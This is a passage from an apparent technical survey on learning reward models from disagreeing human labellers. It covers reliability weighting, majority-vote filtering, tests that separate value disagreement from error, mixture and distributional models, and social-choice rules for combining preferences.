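Without further constraints, Crowd-BT can fit the 60/40 split perfectly by setting η = 1 for the sixty and η = 0 for the forty, and making A's advantage arbitrarily large. The ordinary pooled model infers a narrow lead of 0.41, whereas this fit treats a divided group as unanimous, with forty people who always report the opposite of the truth. A labeller with η = 0 is the anti-rational labeller from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. The labels fit equally well if the forty are reliable and the sixty are reversed, and only the assumption that most people are right excludes this second reading.

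Developers still use and extend these methods. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) learns rewards and workers' reliability together and names Crowd-BT as its closest predecessor. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) tests several methods related to Crowd-BT that give less weight to annotators whose comparisons look nearly random.

A reliability score can also include self-agreement, which is how often a labeller gives the same label when shown the same item again. *Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment with EffiARA* (2025) describes a tool that combines self-agreement with agreement with others and lets the designer set the weight of each. Giving self-agreement more weight protects the scores of labellers who consistently disagree with the others, but it also protects the scores of those who are consistently wrong.

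### Majority votes, contested items and hiring

Simpler filters also remove disagreement. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) says that researchers who train language software usually treat disagreement as a problem to eliminate, by taking a majority vote, having someone adjudicate, or writing labelling rules that maximise agreement. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* says that RLHF developers remove or down-weight items with high disagreement and train reward models to predict the majority label.

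These filters make the majority look larger than it is. The table shows what a pooled model infers if a developer draws labellers at random from a large population split 60/40.

| Treatment of the labels | Share of training labels for A | Inferred gap |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every label | 60% | 0.41 |
| Majority vote of three people | 65% | 0.61 |
| Majority vote of five people | 68% | 0.77 |
| Keep only pairs on which three people agree | 77% | 1.22 |
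| Majority vote of the whole population | 100% | No upper limit |

Keeping only the pairs that labellers judged unanimously discards 72% of all pairs and triples the gap. Because the remaining data show high agreement, the developer may conclude that people hardly disagree.

Hiring can have the same effect before data collection begins. OpenAI screened applicants for InstructGPT labelling partly by how often their labels matched its researchers' labels. If a developer required 80% agreement and its researchers shared the majority's values, the dissenter with 77% would fail and the careless labeller with 80% would pass. The dissenter's view would then be absent from the data, so later audits of the data would not detect it.

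A filter does less damage to minority views if it compares each person's labels with their own other labels rather than with other people's. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found that people often contradicted their own mild preferences, so it built its reward model on the 291 pairs in which someone had called one answer much better. This removes much of the noise without penalising anyone for disagreeing with others, but it also removes mild preferences that are real.

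Dropping contested items can even be the correct method under special conditions. Suppose the population has two equally large groups, and one Boltzmann-rational member of each (β = 1) labels every pair. If A's advantage is d1 for one group and d2 for the other, then

P(both choose A) / P(both choose B) = exp(d1 + d2)

The unanimous pairs therefore give the sum of the two groups' preferences, and half of that is the average. If one group prefers A by 1 and the other prefers B by 10, the ratio of unanimous votes for A to unanimous votes for B is exp(−9), which correctly gives B an average advantage of 4.5. The information comes from the 27% of cases in which someone from the first group picks B by mistake. If nobody erred, the groups would never agree, and no data would remain.

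Shirali and colleagues prove that ignoring contested pairs works for any number of equally large groups. With more than three groups, they show that any method that, like DPO, uses no separate reward model must ignore these pairs to reliably find the best policy for the average. In a test with three simulated groups who preferred long, short and medium-length text, ignoring contested pairs raised a reward model's agreement with the true average from 89.6% to 93.9%. But this approach needs a labeller from every group for every pair, and ordinary filters draw labellers without knowing their groups.

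### Opposite corrections

Corrections raise the same problem. Suppose the delivery robot is on the 3-metre route, which saves 3.4 minutes. One person pushes it onto the corner route, which crosses one metre less of carpet but saves only 3 minutes. The next day, another person pushes it from the 3-metre route onto the 4-metre route, which saves 3.7 minutes. If both put some value on saving time, the first push means keeping the robot off a metre of carpet is worth at least 24 seconds, and the second means it is worth at most 18.

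| What the learner assumes | What it infers about a metre of carpet | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| One faultless person | Nothing fits: the feasible set is empty | Undefined |
| One noisy person | 21 seconds is the best fit | Stays on the 3-metre route |
| Two faultless people | At least 24 seconds for one, at most 18 for the other | Depends on whose wishes it follows |

The noisy reading gives 21 seconds per metre because that value makes both pushes equally surprising. At that value, the best of the six routes is the 3-metre route, which both people had just rejected. They will probably push the robot again, and further pairs of opposite pushes will make the learner more confident that the value is 21.

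The simple update rule from earlier produces a similar stalemate. With a step size of 0.15, the first push lowers the weight on carpet by 0.15 and the second raises it by the same amount. The weight on time falls by 0.06 and then rises by 0.045.

Averaging several pushes before each cut, as Jin and colleagues do, assumes a single user. Equal and opposite pushes from two people average to zero. If three people push one way and two push the other with the same force, the average points in the direction the three pushed, and the cut can permanently discard the weights that describe the other two people's preferences. Someone who pushes harder also has more influence on the average.

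The same happens with edits to text. If 60% of users turn every formal email into a friendly one and the other 40% do the reverse, Misra and colleagues' balance equation fits one ideal policy to both habits, and that policy favours friendly emails by 1.5 to 1. Each user would be satisfied if the system stored their preferred style.

Modelling people separately explains both pushes without treating either as a mistake. It requires the robot to recognise who is pushing it, and the designer still has to choose a rule for deliveries that affect both people. Suppose the true values are 60 seconds per metre for one person and 10 for the other. Averaging their rewards gives 35, so the robot should take the corner. But the two pushes establish only a lower limit for one person and an upper limit for the other, so the robot would need more feedback from each to work this out.

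### The case for pooling

Much disagreement is error, and averaging removes it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a pooled model ranks options by their average reward if people's deviations from that average are independent and follow the same distribution for every option, under a mild condition on the distribution's shape. Deviations would follow this pattern if each labeller misjudged every answer by a random amount. They don't in the Pell Grant example, because opinions vary far more about answers that mention the grant than about answers that do not.

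People often reject their own labels when they review them. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), four annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another, explained their answers, and later reviewed them. In 37.6% of the 500 items, annotators rejected labels they had assigned earlier. The researchers had chosen items on which earlier annotators disagreed, so even disputes that look like differences of interpretation can contain many mistakes. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) lists inattention and unclear guidelines among the usual causes of such noise, and says researchers can generally resolve it by fixing the mistakes or improving the task.

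Reliability weighting also works well when items have right answers. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated annotators who assign products to categories. Dawid–Skene assumes that each item has one true label, which is reasonable for groceries. It recovered 3.0 to 3.5 percentage points more of the true labels than a majority vote when no annotator was worse than chance. Its advantage was 8.7 to 10.8 points when annotators' errors depended on the true category.

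Disagreement about individual items may also have little effect on an overall verdict. *Whose Gold?* compared crowdworkers' and screened experts' judgments of the same pairs of answers from six language models. The two pools disagreed substantially about individual pairs, yet their labels produced the same ranking of the six models. With ten models, however, the same amount of disagreement would change the ranking 86% of the time. Averaging also helps a reward model less than it helps a ranking of whole models, because a reward model has to score individual answers.

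Pooling also makes better use of scarce data. Suppose 100 people each give ten independent labels, and every label has a 60% chance of favouring A. The pooled estimate of that probability has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, compared with 15 points for an estimate based on one person's labels. By chance alone, about 17 of the 100 people would choose B more often than A, and models fitted separately to each person would wrongly show them as preferring B.

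## Telling disagreement about value from error, and keeping it

Pooling works when people disagree by mistake, but not when they want different things. Most datasets contain both kinds of disagreement, so a developer needs to tell them apart. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) groups the sources of disagreement under the data (such as an ambiguous sentence), the task (such as unclear instructions) and the annotators. Annotators' preferences and errors both fall in the last group, which is why they are hard to separate.

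### How much disagreement is about values

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) collected ratings of language-model answers from 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers. Chua and colleagues report that these workers came from 75 countries. Participants first described their background and how they wanted a model to behave. They then rated answers, often to value-laden prompts, without guidelines on what makes an answer good. Each rating is linked to the rater's profile, so researchers can look for patterns in the ratings of a person or group.

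PRISM also contains some accidental repeats. Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 cases in which one person had rated two nearly identical items, and in 20% of them the scores were at least 15 points apart. Some of the variation in PRISM therefore comes from individuals rating inconsistently. The lack of guidelines brings out differences in values but also lets people judge different things.

*Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined 100 contested examples from each of two datasets to find the causes of disagreement. Labellers disagreed about formatting, taste, and whether and how a model should refuse a request. This shows that they had something to disagree about, but not that it was the reason for their choices. A dispute about a refusal, for example, could reflect different attitudes to risk or different beliefs about what the model can do.

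Chua and colleagues let people accept more than one answer. Twenty Malaysians judged three answers to each of 107 prompts on topics such as religion, language and work. Three people judged the answers to each prompt and gave a short reason for every judgment. For 79% of the prompts, two or more answers had majority support, so picking a single winner would discard an answer that most of its judges accepted.

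That figure is weaker evidence of differing values than it looks. Participants accepted 65% of the answers, and if they had accepted that share at random, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more answers with majority support. If we count only answers that all three people accepted, the figure is 21.5%, compared with 18% expected by chance. The written reasons are better evidence. For example, one of the less popular answers, about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, won support because it balanced moral principle against career obligations.

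In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024) had two groups judge 209 pairs of answers. One group was highly educated and specially trained as annotators, and the other was hired from the general public. The groups agreed on 70% of the pairs and gave opposite verdicts on only 4.5%. On the remaining 25.5%, one group called the answers equal and the other preferred one of them.

The questions included mathematics, logic and general knowledge, so differences in knowledge could explain much of the disagreement. On 85 examples, mostly ones on which the groups had disagreed, GPT-4 agreed with the trained annotators 64% of the time and with the public 44% of the time. This suggests that the trained annotators were right more often, although GPT-4 may share their taste.

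| Study | Can it rule out carelessness? | Ambiguous prompts? | Differing knowledge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* | Partly, using the repeats | No | Only as far as the profiles record it |
| *Diverging Preferences* | No | Partly, by reading the prompts | No |
| Chua and colleagues | Partly, using the written reasons | Partly, using the written reasons | Partly, using the written reasons |
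| Yan and colleagues | No | No | No |

These studies show that some disagreement comes from values, but none reliably estimates how much.

### Tests that separate the explanations

A developer can learn more by going back to the same people. Each cause of disagreement should respond differently to four tests.

| Cause | Asking again | Clarifying the question | Correcting a false belief | Asking related questions |
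|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Answers change | Little effect | Little effect | No pattern |
| Ambiguous question | Answers stay the same | People agree | Little effect | Pattern wherever the ambiguity recurs |
| Differing knowledge | Answers stay the same | Little effect | People agree | Pattern wherever the belief matters |
| Differing values | Answers stay the same | Little effect | Little effect | Pattern wherever the value matters |

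Asking people the same questions again measures how much of their disagreement persists, as the comparison of self-agreement with agreement between people showed. Saravanan and colleagues turn this into a decision rule. If many people choose "no preference", the developer should ask more questions or hold back. If few do, the developer should personalise if much of the disagreement persists and average the labels otherwise.

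Applying this rule to single questions takes a lot of data. Suppose both cut-offs are 0.15 and the true values are at least 0.13 away from them. For 95% confidence about one question, Saravanan and colleagues' guarantee requires about 9,000 repeated pairs and 36,000 ordinary labels. In their simulations, 512 ordinary labels and at most 64 of each special kind were enough. Even so, a developer would do better to look for patterns across many questions.

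We can test whether people disagree about facts by correcting a belief and asking them again. The person who sent the delivery robot the usual way round may have underestimated how much time the corner saves. Once told that it saves 3 minutes, a person who would give up 60 seconds per metre of carpet will switch to the corner, but a person who would give up 100 will not. Dandekar and colleagues' experiment with the self-driving car suggests that such beliefs affect labels. Some people may switch only to please whoever corrected them, so a control group should receive a true but irrelevant fact.

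Stated reasons can reveal a false belief or a misreading without a second round of questions. They are less reliable when people make up a reason after choosing, so it helps to check whether the reason predicts their other answers. For example, someone who says they care about carpets should accept a delay whenever it is short enough per metre of carpet.

Ghafouri and colleagues call this cross-item consistency. To find people who consistently read a word such as "helpful" in their own way, they recommend interviews or statistical checks for items that work differently in different groups.

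### What a few labels per person reveal

Developers often have only one label from each person. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) proves that even infinitely many people would then not be enough to identify how preferences vary. Suppose half of the robot's users have weights of 1 for time and −1 for carpet, and the other half have −1 and 1. The two halves have opposite and equally strong preferences between any two routes, so every vote is a tie, just as it would be if all users were indifferent.

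Chidambaram and colleagues cite an econometric theorem that one choice among three options per person can be enough to tell disagreement about value from error. Suppose half of the labellers value an answer at 2 points, the other half value it at −2, and everyone values two alternatives at 0. Against either alternative alone, the answer gets half the votes, just as it would if everyone were indifferent. In a three-way choice with β = 1, 79% of the people who like it choose it and 6% of those who dislike it do, which gives it 42.5% of the votes overall. Indifferent labellers would give it a third.

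If all the labellers liked the answer slightly, it could also get 42.5% of the three-way votes, but it would then win 60% of the two-way votes. The two kinds of vote together therefore distinguish a divided group from one that shares a mild preference. The general theorem requires that the options vary in every relevant feature and that people's preferences be unrelated to the options they see.

It also requires people to follow the Boltzmann formula when they have three options, a case in which Bobu and colleagues found the formula unreliable. If the two alternatives are near-copies, people may treat them as one option. Indifferent labellers would then give the remaining answer up to half the votes, and the learner would infer a strong disagreement that does not exist.

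Two comparisons per person can also be enough to tell disagreement from error. In the example, someone who likes or dislikes the answer picks it in both comparisons or in neither 79% of the time, compared with 50% for an indifferent person. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, report that two comparisons per person are enough to identify the whole distribution of preferences under mild conditions. They add that response times can carry information about how strongly people feel.

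In a toy experiment, *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) recovered two labellers' separate preferences without knowing who had given which label. This is consistent with the proof about single comparisons, because the learner assumed the correct model of how two labellers behaved, which added information that the labels alone did not provide.

Learning one person's reward function takes many more labels. According to Chidambaram and colleagues, the number of varied comparisons must grow with the number of weights. The delivery robot has few enough weights for this to be practical, but a neural network fitted from scratch to each user has far too many.

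All these results concern how labelling varies between people, whatever the cause. If half of the labellers share a false belief, they look like a group with different values, so identifying the groups does not replace the tests above.

### Predicting a range of rewards

Siththaranjan and colleagues introduced distributional preference learning, which gives each answer a range of possible rewards instead of a single number. The learner treats each label as a comparison between one random draw from each answer's range, and adjusts the ranges to make the labels likely.

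Suppose an answer wins 60% of votes against a poor answer and 40% against an excellent one. If each answer has a single score, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that the excellent answer beats the poor one 69% of the time. If it actually wins 95% of the time, single scores cannot fit all three percentages. Giving the first answer a wide range of scores can fit them, because some people then rate it above the excellent answer and others rate it below the poor one.

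A cautious system can then choose answers by the low end of the range instead of the average. Siththaranjan and colleagues found that this made reward models trained on mixed labels less likely to favour harmful replies.

The method cannot distinguish disagreement about values from error, since careless labels widen the range just as real disagreement does. The width of the range also depends on assumptions about the labellers, because standard methods cannot estimate the variation in preferences from anonymous labels, as Shirali and colleagues proved. A wide range is a good reason to investigate an answer, but it doesn't show who disagrees or why.

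### Separate models for separate groups

A mixture model assumes that each labeller belongs to one of a few types. Chidambaram and colleagues train a language model for each type by repeating two steps:

1. For every labeller, calculate the probability that they belong to each type, using all of their labels.
2. Retrain each type's model, giving each labeller's choices a weight equal to that probability.

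Suppose two equally common types of labeller have opposite preferences, and each picks its preferred answer 73% of the time. A labeller who picks one type's preferred answer in four out of five comparisons then has a 95% chance of belonging to that type. This lets the learner combine sparse labels from similar people, which a separate model for each person could not do.

The method assumes that errors within each type follow the Boltzmann model. It splits a careless labeller between types, but it can give labellers who share a mistake a model of their own.

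Chidambaram and colleagues tested the method on simulated labellers, each with one of three personalities, two of which were exact opposites. Each labeller made one choice. The table shows how often the best-matching model agreed with each personality's choices.

| Training | First personality | Its opposite | Third personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pooled model | 53% | 51% | 67% |
| Mixture, choices between two | 52% | 55% | 65% |
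| Mixture, choices among three | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Separate models, personalities known | 76% | 77% | 71% |

Three-way choices helped with the two opposites, as the theory predicts, but gave the learner only part of the benefit of knowing which labeller was which.

In a second test, the researchers simulated labellers from opinion polls in Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, with 32 questions for each person. Compared with one pooled model, the mixture raised accuracy in choosing the right answer by 2.9 percentage points for Britain, the smallest group, and by 1.3 for Pakistan, but lowered it by 1.7 for Indonesia and 0.7 for Mexico. The mixture separated preferred from rejected answers by wider margins for all four countries, including the two where its accuracy was lower.

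### Protecting the worst-off group

Max-min training maximises the reward of the worst-off group. Chidambaram and colleagues use a variant that minimises the largest regret of any group, meaning how much the group loses compared with its own favourite option.

Suppose 90 of the robot's 100 users would accept a 12-second delay to keep it off a metre of carpet, and the other 10 would accept a two-minute delay.

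| Metres of carpet | Reward for each of the 90 | Reward for each of the 10 | Average reward | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.9 |
| 1 | 1.6 | −0.2 | 1.42 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 2.6 | −1 | 2.24 | 1 |
| 3 | 2.8 | −2.6 | 2.26 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 2.9 | −4.3 | 2.18 | 4.3 |
| 6 | 2.8 | −8 | 1.72 | 8 |

Even a designer who knows everyone's values perfectly can get four different answers, depending on the rule for combining those values. Majority rule gives the 4-metre route, and maximising the average gives the 3-metre route. Minimising the largest regret gives the corner route, with 2 metres, and max-min gives the usual way round, with none.

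Max-min also depends on the absolute level of each group's scores, which comparisons cannot reveal. Adding 5 points to every score for the 10 would not change any of their choices, but it would move the max-min choice to the corner route. Regret avoids this problem because it measures each group against its own best option, but like averaging, it still requires a way to compare one group's points with another's.

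Both rules are sensitive to errors because a group's influence does not depend on its size. If one careless labeller in a hundred formed a separate group, that person's labels could determine the route for everyone.

In Chidambaram and colleagues' simulations, minimising the largest regret reduced it from 3.18 under a pooled model to 1.73 on the opinion polls (46%), and from 4.14 to 3.44 on the personalities (17%). These figures describe the groups the algorithm inferred, so they don't show whether it would protect a minority it failed to find.

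### Choosing whose views count

Jury learning (Gordon et al., 2022) predicts how individual labellers would judge a new item, then combines the predictions for a jury whose makeup the developer chooses. If a minority makes up 10% of the population, a randomly drawn jury of 12 has no minority members 28% of the time. A developer could instead reserve six seats for members of a group that often faces online abuse.

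The developer has to justify the choice of jurors openly, whereas a pooled model reflects the views of whoever happened to label the data. But the predicted votes include each juror's habitual mistakes, and the method works only if the predictions are accurate.

Language models could supply such predictions cheaply if they could identify where people disagree. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models predict the share of people who would give each label, using datasets on hate speech, emotions and chatbot helpfulness. It compares models trained with verifiable rewards to reason against ordinary chat models built on the same base models.

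On the most contested items, the reasoning models predicted the split better than the ordinary models in only 18% of 50 comparisons. Making them reason for longer rarely helped. Asking the ordinary models to reason step by step improved their predictions in 70% of comparisons, so reasoning itself is probably not the cause of the reasoning models' poorer results. Ni and colleagues suggest that training on problems with one right answer makes models worse at representing several defensible answers. In a sample of 40 cases, the reasoning models mostly assumed that everyone would apply the labelling guidelines the same way.

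For chatbot helpfulness, the average error on contested items was 24 percentage points for the reasoning models, 27 for the ordinary models and 20 for the ordinary models when they reasoned step by step. The minority on these items was always between a third and a half of labellers, so always guessing 50% would have been off by at most 17 points. The reasoning models were from the DeepSeek-R1 family, released in early 2025, and newer models may do better. On this evidence, simulated jurors are a poor substitute for real ones on the questions where the choice of jury matters most.

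### Keeping errors, or discarding values

A developer who preserves all disagreement will also preserve some mistakes and prejudices, but removing everything that looks like error will remove some minority values. How much harm either approach does depends on the rule that combines people's views.

Suppose the 10 users in the example are misinformed about how hard carpets are to clean, and would otherwise agree with the 90. If the designer treats their labels as values, everyone loses 2.9 points per delivery under max-min, but only 0.3 under minimising regret. If instead their values are real but the designer dismisses them as errors, the robot takes the 4-metre route, and each of the 10 loses 3.3 points compared with the corner route. A compromise can therefore be much safer than either extreme when it is unclear whether a minority is mistaken.

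Prejudice is harder to deal with because it can pass every test for telling disagreement about value from error. A labeller who always rates insults against one ethnic group as harmless will give the same answer when asked again, apply it across items and perhaps keep it after learning the facts. Saravanan and colleagues say that lasting disagreement does not always deserve respect, and Chua and colleagues say the same about answers with less support. A developer who excludes such labels has to make a moral judgment, which is a normative assumption of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann showed to be unavoidable.

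Filtering by consistency seems more neutral. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little about who was inconsistent, so such a filter may not remove any one social group. It did, however, favour stricter raters. A developer who stores every label with the labeller's identity and reasons can revisit filtering decisions later, which is impossible if only the majority votes are kept.

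### Choosing a rule

A system can often avoid combining people's views by giving each user the answer that suits them. It cannot do so when a decision affects several people, as when the robot crosses a shared carpet or a developer decides which dangerous requests a model should refuse. Someone then has to choose a rule for combining their views, and social choice theory studies the properties of such rules.

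Halpern and colleagues argue that developers already use voting rules without naming them. Ordinary reward learning ranks answers by Borda count. If the developer first replaces each comparison with the answer most labellers preferred, the result is the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win. Naming the rule lets people check whether it has the properties they want.

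Unanimity is a basic property, meaning that if everyone prefers one answer to another, the learned reward should score that answer higher. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof by Ge and colleagues that reward models with a limited set of features can violate unanimity. Suppose a model scores answers by their detail and warmth, measured relative to a plain answer. Sixty labellers give these features weights of 3 and −1, forty give them weights of −1 and 3, and nobody makes a mistake.

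| Answer | Detail | Warmth | Score for the 60 | Score for the 40 | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slightly improved | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.02 |
| Curt | 0 | −2 | 2 | −6 | 0.22 |
| Detailed but cold | 10 | −10 | 40 | −40 | 0.48 |

Everyone prefers the slightly improved answer to the plain one, but the pooled model ranks it lower. The curt answer wins 60% of its votes against the plain one, which pushes the weight on warmth below zero. With that change alone, the detailed but cold answer would score too high for its 60% support, so the weight on detail becomes negative too. The plain and improved answers are so similar that misordering them barely worsens the fit.

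Social choice also offers a measure of how badly a rule can fail, called distortion. It is the highest average reward that any policy could achieve divided by the average that the rule achieves, in the worst case that fits the labels. Halpern and colleagues report that, for Boltzmann-rational labellers with rewards between 0 and 1, the distortion of standard reward learning can reach at least about β when β is large. With one comparison per person, no rule can guarantee a distortion below about β/2 for these labellers.

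Nash learning from human feedback skips the reward function and trains a model to do well in head-to-head votes against any alternative. This matters when majority preferences form a cycle. If three equally large groups rank the answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. A reward function can't represent this cycle because it gives each answer a single score. Nash learning gives each answer a third of the time.

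However, the same method always chooses A when a population splits 60/40 between A and B, so it offers the minority no protection. Borda count is more likely to choose compromise options, including bland ones. Arrow's theorem of 1951 shows that, with three or more options, no rule for combining individual rankings into a collective one can always respect unanimity, ignore irrelevant alternatives and avoid giving one person all the power.

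The choice of options is also a practical problem for language models, because they can produce many paraphrases of the same answer. Adding near-copies of an answer can change the rewards that standard training learns for other answers. One remedy is to give less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but the developer must then decide which answers count as close.

Another objection is that votes alone do not contain enough information to apply rules that many people would consider fair. Maximising the average reward, which Shirali and colleagues recommend for a single model, already requires more than votes. Halpern and colleagues give an example where even the average is not enough to decide. One answer is worth 2 points to everyone, and another is worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. Both average 2 points, but multiplying people's rewards instead of adding them favours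 the first answer, which everyone values equally. One comparison per person is not enough to apply such a rule.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend that developers check that responses express preferences before combining them, since a voting rule counts a random click the same as a considered judgment. Voting rules also count only the people who supplied labels, so a rule can be fair to every labeller and still leave out the people its decisions affect most. Halpern and colleagues point out that the results must generalise from those annotators to everyone who uses the system.
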